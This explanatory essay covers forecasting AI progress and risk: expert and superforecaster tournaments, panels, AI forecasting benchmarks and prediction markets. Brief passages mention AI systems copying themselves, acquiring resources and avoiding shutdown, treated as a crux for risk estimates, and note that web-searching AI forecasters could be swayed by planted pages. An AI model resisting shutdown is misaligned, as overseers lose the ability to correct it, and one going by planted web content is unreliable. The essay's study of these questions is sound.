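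Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, not a statistically significant difference. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done very badly on the AI tests, where scores rose a lot, so its good average across all questions is no reason to use it for AI.

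Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the groups. For questions like these, pooling the answers mattered much more than whether they came from experts or superforecasters. Even the medians had only a weak lead over the no-change rule and no demonstrable lead over trend extrapolation.

### Track records and beliefs about 2100

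The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly given low estimates of extinction risk, or mostly high ones, that would have been a reason to favour similar estimates.

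The data do rule out a strong connection between the measured scores and beliefs about 2100. With 169 people, chance alone rarely produces a correlation larger than about 0.15 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.4 would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. The data don't support campaigners on either side who claim that the accurate forecasters agree with them.

Forecasting skill could still be relevant to judging long-run risk despite this result. A score on 38 questions is partly luck, which weakens the measured correlation between skill and beliefs. Suppose that only 30% of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16, which is barely distinguishable from zero. In addition, many of the questions were about hydrogen, carbon capture or weapons, and skill at those may have little to do with judging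 AI.

Hadshar reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts were less worried about extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. This would be a reason to prefer the lower figures if people who predict other forecasters well also predict real events well. But the superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together. Accuracy about real events has since shown no visible link with risk estimates, which further weakens the case for the lower figures.

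More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would be further substantial evidence in the experts' favor. The questions on catastrophe will probably not show which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that no catastrophe would occur by 2030, and AI experts gave 99.65%, so if none does, the two groups will score almost the same under any scoring rule.

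### Eleven worried people and eleven unworried ones

One response to the stalemate was to put fewer people together for longer. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week "adversarial collaboration", a joint project between people who disagree, held in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

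The project defined "existential catastrophe" more narrowly than the tournament defined "catastrophe". It meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
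|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even these small changes did not all result from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4, its leading model at the time.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. However, the researchers picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the project is a poor guide to how much a typical pair of experts would change their views.

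The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

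It would close so little of the gap because the sceptics were almost sure that the answer would barely change their estimate of the risk. They gave such a finding a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which is still a twentieth of the concerned group's 20%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if the finding does not happen.

The groups also differed on which evidence would change their estimates. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would also have changed their estimates sharply if great powers went to war. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Neither group expected to learn much from near-term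 economic effects or from progress in most AI abilities. AI systems improved faster on mathematics and reading tests than the tournament's forecasters had predicted, but neither group had said that this kind of evidence would change its mind.

Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat a trusted colleague's change of view as a sign of important news. That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a group can keep the same estimate long after the evidence has changed.

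The two groups disagree much less about longer periods. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Summarising the disagreement as "0.12% against 20%" gives the impression that the sceptics think AI is safe, when most of them expect its effects to come slowly.

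### The longitudinal panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer new questions about AI roughly every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy research, along with 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. This is much less thought per person than the tournament required, but surveying the same people repeatedly shows how their opinions change as AI develops.

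The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the definition covers every such occupation, slow progress in just one could delay the date by years.

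The 2050 figure is also conditional on more than half the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that a probability of 80%. Someone who held both median views would see a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

The same report includes forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, which METR measures by how long the tasks take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that any model could complete 80% of the time took an expert 1.5 hours. The median expert in the survey expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already over four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the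 year.

The experts' longer-term forecast implies slower progress than their shorter-term one. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The superforecasters' answer, 2028, was closer to the trend implied by their own shorter-term forecast. In the tournament, simple trend extrapolation had been at least as accurate as the pooled forecasts, so a panel needs a good reason to expect a trend to break.

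AI has also moved quickly on other questions the institute has put to experts. Between August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of seven famous problems in mathematics. About fourteen months later, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A separate Forecasting Research Institute study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters found that AI had crossed one critical threshold in early 2025 that most of the experts had not expected it to reach until 2030. People notice the forecasts that AI has overtaken more than those it has fallen short of, so these cases are not a random sample. But together with the tournament results,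 they make it likely that expert panels have been underestimating the speed of AI progress.

LEAP's members seem to be learning from this. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to the credit card and 10 to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The news in those months brought the groups closer on this question, halving the gap between them, whereas four months of argument in 2022 had hardly changed anyone's views on extinction.

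Despite faster progress, the panel's risk estimates remain far from those of the Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts estimated 0.35% and 5%. The lower figure for 2050 is not evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two groups are made up of different people, most of LEAP's experts do not specialize in AI risk, and small differences in wording matter at such low probabilities.

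The panel also asks questions that cannot be resolved directly, and some of these resolve by what panellists say later, as the AGI question does. One early question offered three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later judge each to be the closest match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

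### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-run events about as well as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks this on ForecastBench, a continuing test that draws some questions automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute extended the trend in a straight line and predicted that models would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026.

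They were slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time.

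Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how those forecasters would have done on today's questions, and it accepts that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. Human forecasters also have better tools now. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a research review by the forecasting site Metaculus, cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from an AI model made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

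Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters can score well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the current market price, which the benchmark gives them. Of the 527 human and machine forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 did worse than the market price and none reliably beat it. Two forecasters may therefore have nearly equal scores on these questions only because both stayed close to the market price.

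Metaculus avoids the first of these objections by having people and machines answer the same new questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
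| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system. AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but had argued a year earlier that they could not compete with the best human forecasters.

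Pooling machine forecasts helps only if the organiser is selective about which systems to include. The average of all 274 systems in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the ten best. The harm from adding weak systems apparently outweighed the benefit of having more forecasts. Similarly, the Good Judgment Project's polls improved when the project gave more weight to people with strong records.

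AI models can forecast cheaply and repeatedly, which allows some new studies that a human panel would soon tire of. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard that Harford describes, has a group of leading models search the web, read sources and estimate the probability of various disasters every week. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

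But the models' record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions that resolve within weeks or months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that researchers now need to learn how the models' accuracy declines on less ordinary questions, starting with conditional ones. Models, like human forecasters, have no track record on extinction by 2100. They have also processed much of what the human experts wrote, so estimates that resemble human ones may repeat those views rather than confirm them. And because the models search the open web for evidence, a company or campaign could try to influence their forecasts by publishing pages for them to find, without recruiting a panellist or placing a bet.

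## Prediction market prices on AI questions

A prediction market produces a meaningful price for a question only if enough people want to bet on it, whereas members of a forecasting panel answer the questions the organiser chooses, whether or not they find them interesting. The AI contracts with the most trading concern which company will lead a ranking at the end of the month or when a new model will come out. Questions about the longer run attract much less trading.

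### What people trade

Every month, Polymarket traders bet on which company will have the best AI model. "Best" means first place on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by asking users to compare their answers. Kalshi runs a similar contest, but each of its contracts names a model instead of a company. The monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $143 million in trading on Polymarket and $9.9 million on Kalshi from January to October 2026. Polymarket's monthly total fell from $29 million in January to $4.2 million in October.

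Trading volume is a poor guide to how much thought has gone into a price. Kalshi's figure counts each contract as a dollar, so someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 1 cent each pays $10 and adds $1,000 to the total. On Polymarket, a contract on the Chinese delivery company Meituan accounted for $7.5 million of the January volume, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*, and ended at zero.

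Other contracts concern the companies themselves. As of June 2026, people had traded $333,000 on whether Anthropic's valuation would reach $1.75 trillion by the end of the year, according to Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of July*. They had traded another $110,000 on whether US customers would regain access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 by 15 June, according to Struct's *Will xAI have the #3 AI model at the end of January*.

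AI questions account for a small share of prediction market trading. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed $23.7 billion of Polymarket purchases made between November 2022 and March 2026. All technology questions together made up 1.1% of the money, compared with 37% for sports and 28% for politics. On Kalshi, sports accounted for 81% of monthly volume in late 2025, according to *Mantic Monday*.

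The play-money site Manifold has more questions about the distant future but few traders on some of them. In July 2025, its question *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem*, which runs until 2100, had 46 traders and a volume of 2,400 mana, worth $24 at Manifold's early-2024 donation rate. A question about whether AI would win a mathematics contest that month had 2,900 traders and a volume of 5 million mana.

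Kalshi and Polymarket have also listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. These contracts depend on what one company chooses to say, so their prices are a poor measure of when AGI will exist. Contracts on extinction are also flawed because, as described earlier, a buyer who is right can never collect.

Metaculus, which journalists often quote alongside these exchanges, is a forecasting site rather than a market. Its users state probabilities or dates, stake no money and receive scores when a question resolves. A user called qumeric (2022) asked in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* when AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The community's forecast was 28 November 2025, and the question resolved to 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier. On a market, anyone who expected the earlier date could have profited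 by trading on it.

### Prices before the outcome

These are prices for five AI questions whose outcome is now known:

| Question | Price of "yes" before the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad? (Manifold) | About 70% in spring, 45% a week before | Yes, July 2025 |
| Will OpenAI release GPT-5.5 by 30 June 2026? (Polymarket) | About 95% before the launch | Yes, 23 April 2026 |
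| Will Anthropic have the top-ranked model at the end of June 2026? (Polymarket) | 87% with 17 days left, 90% with 15 | Yes |
| Will AI first solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025–2029? (Manifold) | 55% about 14 months before | Yes, September 2026 |
| Will anyone prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2028? (Manifold) | 14% about 13 months before | Proved, November 2026 |

The olympiad question began as a disagreement between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. In February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Manifold hosted a market based on their disagreement, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. At one point traders pushed the price to 85%, a jump that one of them called "a pretty crazy vibeshift" in the comments.

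The price then fell as the contest approached. It was 45% by 12 July 2025 and about 26% just before the result, according to one person following the market, who attributed the low price to the lack of news that any company was making an attempt. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that its model had solved five of the six problems, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) says that prediction markets had priced gold as unlikely. A forecast of 45% has a Brier score of 0.30 when the event happens, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The earlier price of 85% would have scored 0.02.

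The market on GPT-5.5 did better. Its price hovered around 95% before the launch, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (Miller, 2026). This was a fairly easy forecast, since the model came out more than two months before the deadline.

The ranking market was also right, but so was the much simpler method of naming the previous month's winner. In DeFi Rate's list of Polymarket winners from August 2025 to October 2026, that method would have been right in 12 of 14 cases, or 86% of the time, which is close to the market's 87% probability for Anthropic in mid-June.

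The mathematics questions had very few traders. Manifold's users gave a 55% chance that AI would first solve a Millennium Prize problem between 2025 and 2029. Scientific American reported the first such solution, by OpenAI's model, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow. In October 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028* put the chance of no proof at 86%. They divided the rest between people working alone (3%), AI alone (3%) and the two together (8%). The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky notes that one week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

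All five events happened, so anyone who always bet on AI would have won every time. The list is therefore a poor test of whether markets underestimate AI in general. Testing that would require a large sample of AI contracts, including those on breakthroughs that never happened.

### How well calibrated are technology prices?

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's set of 3,656 resolved technology contracts on Polymarket comes closest to such a sample. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until the contract resolved. Purchases below 10 cents lost 20.7% on average when every contract counted equally, with a 95% interval from 5.6% to 35.7%. Purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose a fifth of their money, those contracts pay out about 4% of the time.

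So traders seem to pay too much for contracts on unlikely technological events, which is a common pattern in betting. The evidence is weaker when the researchers weight purchases by the money spent, with an average loss of 18.9% and an interval from a 42.3% loss to a 4.5% gain. The category mixes AI with other technology, so AI contracts might behave differently.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied how accuracy depends on the time left until a contract resolves, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. He fitted an equation that converts the odds implied by a price into the odds at which such contracts actually pay out:

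ln(true odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(price odds)

Prices are calibrated if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and too close to 50% if *b* is above 1. On Kalshi, the average *b* across subjects and trade sizes rose from 0.99 for trades in the last hour before the outcome to 1.32 for trades more than a month before it. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1.32, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a true chance of about 5%, and a price of 70 cents to about 75%.

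AI has no category of its own in Le's study either. His "other" group on Polymarket, which includes technology launches along with celebrity events and internet jokes, contains 42.5% of contracts. The subjects he could compare had very different *b* values, such as 1.73 for political prices more than a month out and 0.96 for entertainment prices, so applying the average to an AI contract is a guess. His longest time band also starts at one month, and a contract on AI in 2050 is far outside his data.

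Polymarket reports a Brier score of 0.02 for markets with more than $1 million in trading volume, which looks excellent, compared with 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000. Easy questions among the high-volume markets may explain some of that gap. The Meituan contract, for example, had $7.5 million in volume, and a price near zero would have given it an almost perfect score.

### Trading on inside knowledge

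Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders have to guess, such as release dates. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The accounts may have belonged to insiders or to people who guessed well from public hints.

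OpenAI later confirmed one case, in which it fired an employee who had used confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, but said its policies forbid using confidential information for personal gain. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that WIRED also cited the data company Unusual Whales, which had flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as a large bet from a new account. A confident newcomer could also make such a bet, so the flagged positions are not proven insider trades.

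US prosecutors have brought insider trading cases over prediction market bets unrelated to AI. On 23 April 2026, they charged Gannon Van Dyke, an army sergeant, with using classified information about an American operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes this as the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. In May, the authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer whom they accuse of making more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for on Google, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

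Some people welcome insiders because their trades reveal what they know. If a contract on a release this week jumps from 30% to 90%, the public learns days early that the release is likely, without anyone leaking a document. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information, saying they provide a "signal". Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, now emphasises detection, arguing that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*).

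One argument against insider trading is that it can keep outsiders' information out of the price. Suppose outsiders think a model has a 50% chance of being released by Friday, and a dealer offers to buy a contract that pays $1 if it is for 48 cents and sell it for 52. The dealer expects to make 2 cents on each trade with an outsider, but loses 48 cents on each trade with an insider, who trades only on the winning side. If one customer in ten is an insider, the dealer loses an average of 3 cents per trade, and to break even must buy at 45 cents and sell at 55. If three in ten are insiders, the dealer must buy at 35 and sell at 65. An outsider with good reason to think the chance is 60% then can't expect to profit from trading, so their information doesn't reach the price.

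Betting can also give employees bad incentives. An AI company employee who has bet on a release by Friday has a reason to oppose a delay, even if the safety team needs another week, and one who has bet on a delay has a reason to cause it. The known bets are small, but a contract on whether a company will report a serious AI accident would give staff a reason to let one happen or to hide it.

Insider trading on release dates has little benefit, because the public soon learns the date anyway. Inside knowledge matters much more for questions about AI risk, where employees may have seen dangerous test results that outsiders have not. Company bans on insider trading keep most of that knowledge out of prices. An employee could also explain what had gone wrong by reporting such a result to a regulator, but not by betting on it.

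### One olympiad, several answers

Traders bet on the contract's wording, which can differ a lot from its title. In spring 2025, a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noted that AI's chance of gold was priced at 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another user suggested that the real-money contracts probably required an open-source AI, one that anyone could download. The prices could both have been right if AI had a 70% chance of gold and 43% of those wins would have met the open-source condition, since 43% of 70% is about 30%.

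Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*, which cost 30 cents in April, relied on the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets to verify the result. Polymarket's contract was to pay out if "any AI gets a gold medal", but it named two sources for deciding this, the IMO Grand Challenge and a prize called the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad. The IMO Grand Challenge required developers to publish their system before the contest, and neither OpenAI nor Google had done that. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* shows 929 traders, $1 million in volume and final trades at a tenth of a cent for "yes", so anyone who read only the title and the price would have concluded that AI had failed.

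A smaller Manifold market on whether an AI that the public could already use would win gold resolved to "no" ten days after OpenAI's announcement (*Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, 2025). The main Manifold market, which required only that Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledge that an AI had succeeded, resolved to "yes". But Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky's was about whether the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Manifold had earlier closed a version with cash-like prizes because its criteria were "not really good enough", according to a comment on the site.

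Christiano tried to settle the doubts in advance by publishing a long list of conditions. The AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, it would get no partial credit, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report only the best one. If the grading was still unclear, he would use his own estimate of the probability that the AI deserved gold. So the result of a market with 2,900 traders depended largely on two people, both of whom had a public forecast to defend.

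The monthly ranking contests avoid most of this by relying on a public leaderboard, but small differences between the exchanges' rules can still affect the result. For December 2026, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon, so a new leader between those times would change only Polymarket's result. If two companies remain tied, Polymarket chooses the one that comes first alphabetically. Kalshi pays only on models it has listed, and in October none of its three listed models came first.

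The Riemann market may still resolve to "no proof" even though the Lean community, whose software checks proofs by computer, has verified the proof. Manifold's contract also requires publication in a prestigious journal, which could take years. Another Manifold contract, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027*, traded at 5% and should resolve to "no" because Claude belongs to Anthropic. That low price was right about OpenAI, but it would have misled anyone who read it as the chance that the hypothesis would be proved at all.

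### When token holders decide

On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and if nobody objects in time, the contract pays out on that outcome. If traders keep objecting, the question goes to the UMA holders mentioned earlier rather than to a judge on Polymarket's staff. The holders have one vote per token, so the vote is weighted by wealth, much like those in the DAOs described earlier.

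A single large token holder can strongly influence how a contract resolves. In March 2025, traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The contract resolved to "yes" although the two governments had not signed a deal. According to news reports, one UMA holder had used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its guidance to traders but refused refunds.

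A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other holders must have voted the same way. Because voting on the losing side carries a penalty, a small holder who expects a large bloc to win does better by joining it, even if she thinks it is wrong. A large holder can also bet on the contract before voting on it, and may gain more from the bet than she risks in the vote.

Disputes have continued on much larger contracts. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a US–Iran ceasefire in April 2026, on which people had traded more than $170 million, led to new arguments about settlement and inside information. It is still easier to establish whether two governments have agreed to something than whether an AI system is generally intelligent, or whether AI caused a disaster that also involved human error. A trader in a contract on either AI question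 would have to predict the token holders' vote as well as the event.

### What long-dated prices are good for

A small amount of money can move the price in a prediction market, even one about a well-known company. After the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, the chance on Polymarket that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. *Mantic Monday* interpreted the rebound as a sign that the designation had done little harm. But a reader who later checked the outstanding orders calculated that about $370 could have pushed the price from 90% to 75%, so one person could have caused either move.

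Long-dated AI questions can be even more thinly traded. The 14% chance of a Riemann proof came from 20 traders and a total volume of 363 mana, less than $4 at Manifold's old donation rate. Someone who disagreed with that estimate, or who wanted to mislead the public, could have changed it for a few dollars. The experiments on Manifold suggest that much of the change would have lasted for weeks.

A sudden move in a price like this is a reason to look for news, and traders' comments often help explain it. Comparing the prices of two contracts on the same exchange with the same deadline is safer than reading either price as a probability, because the cost of locking up money distorts both in a similar way. Before quoting a long-dated price on AI risk, a reader can check how much money it would take to move it by ten points. If a few hundred dollars would be enough, the price is weaker evidence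 than a careful forecast from one well-informed person, whose reasons readers can question.
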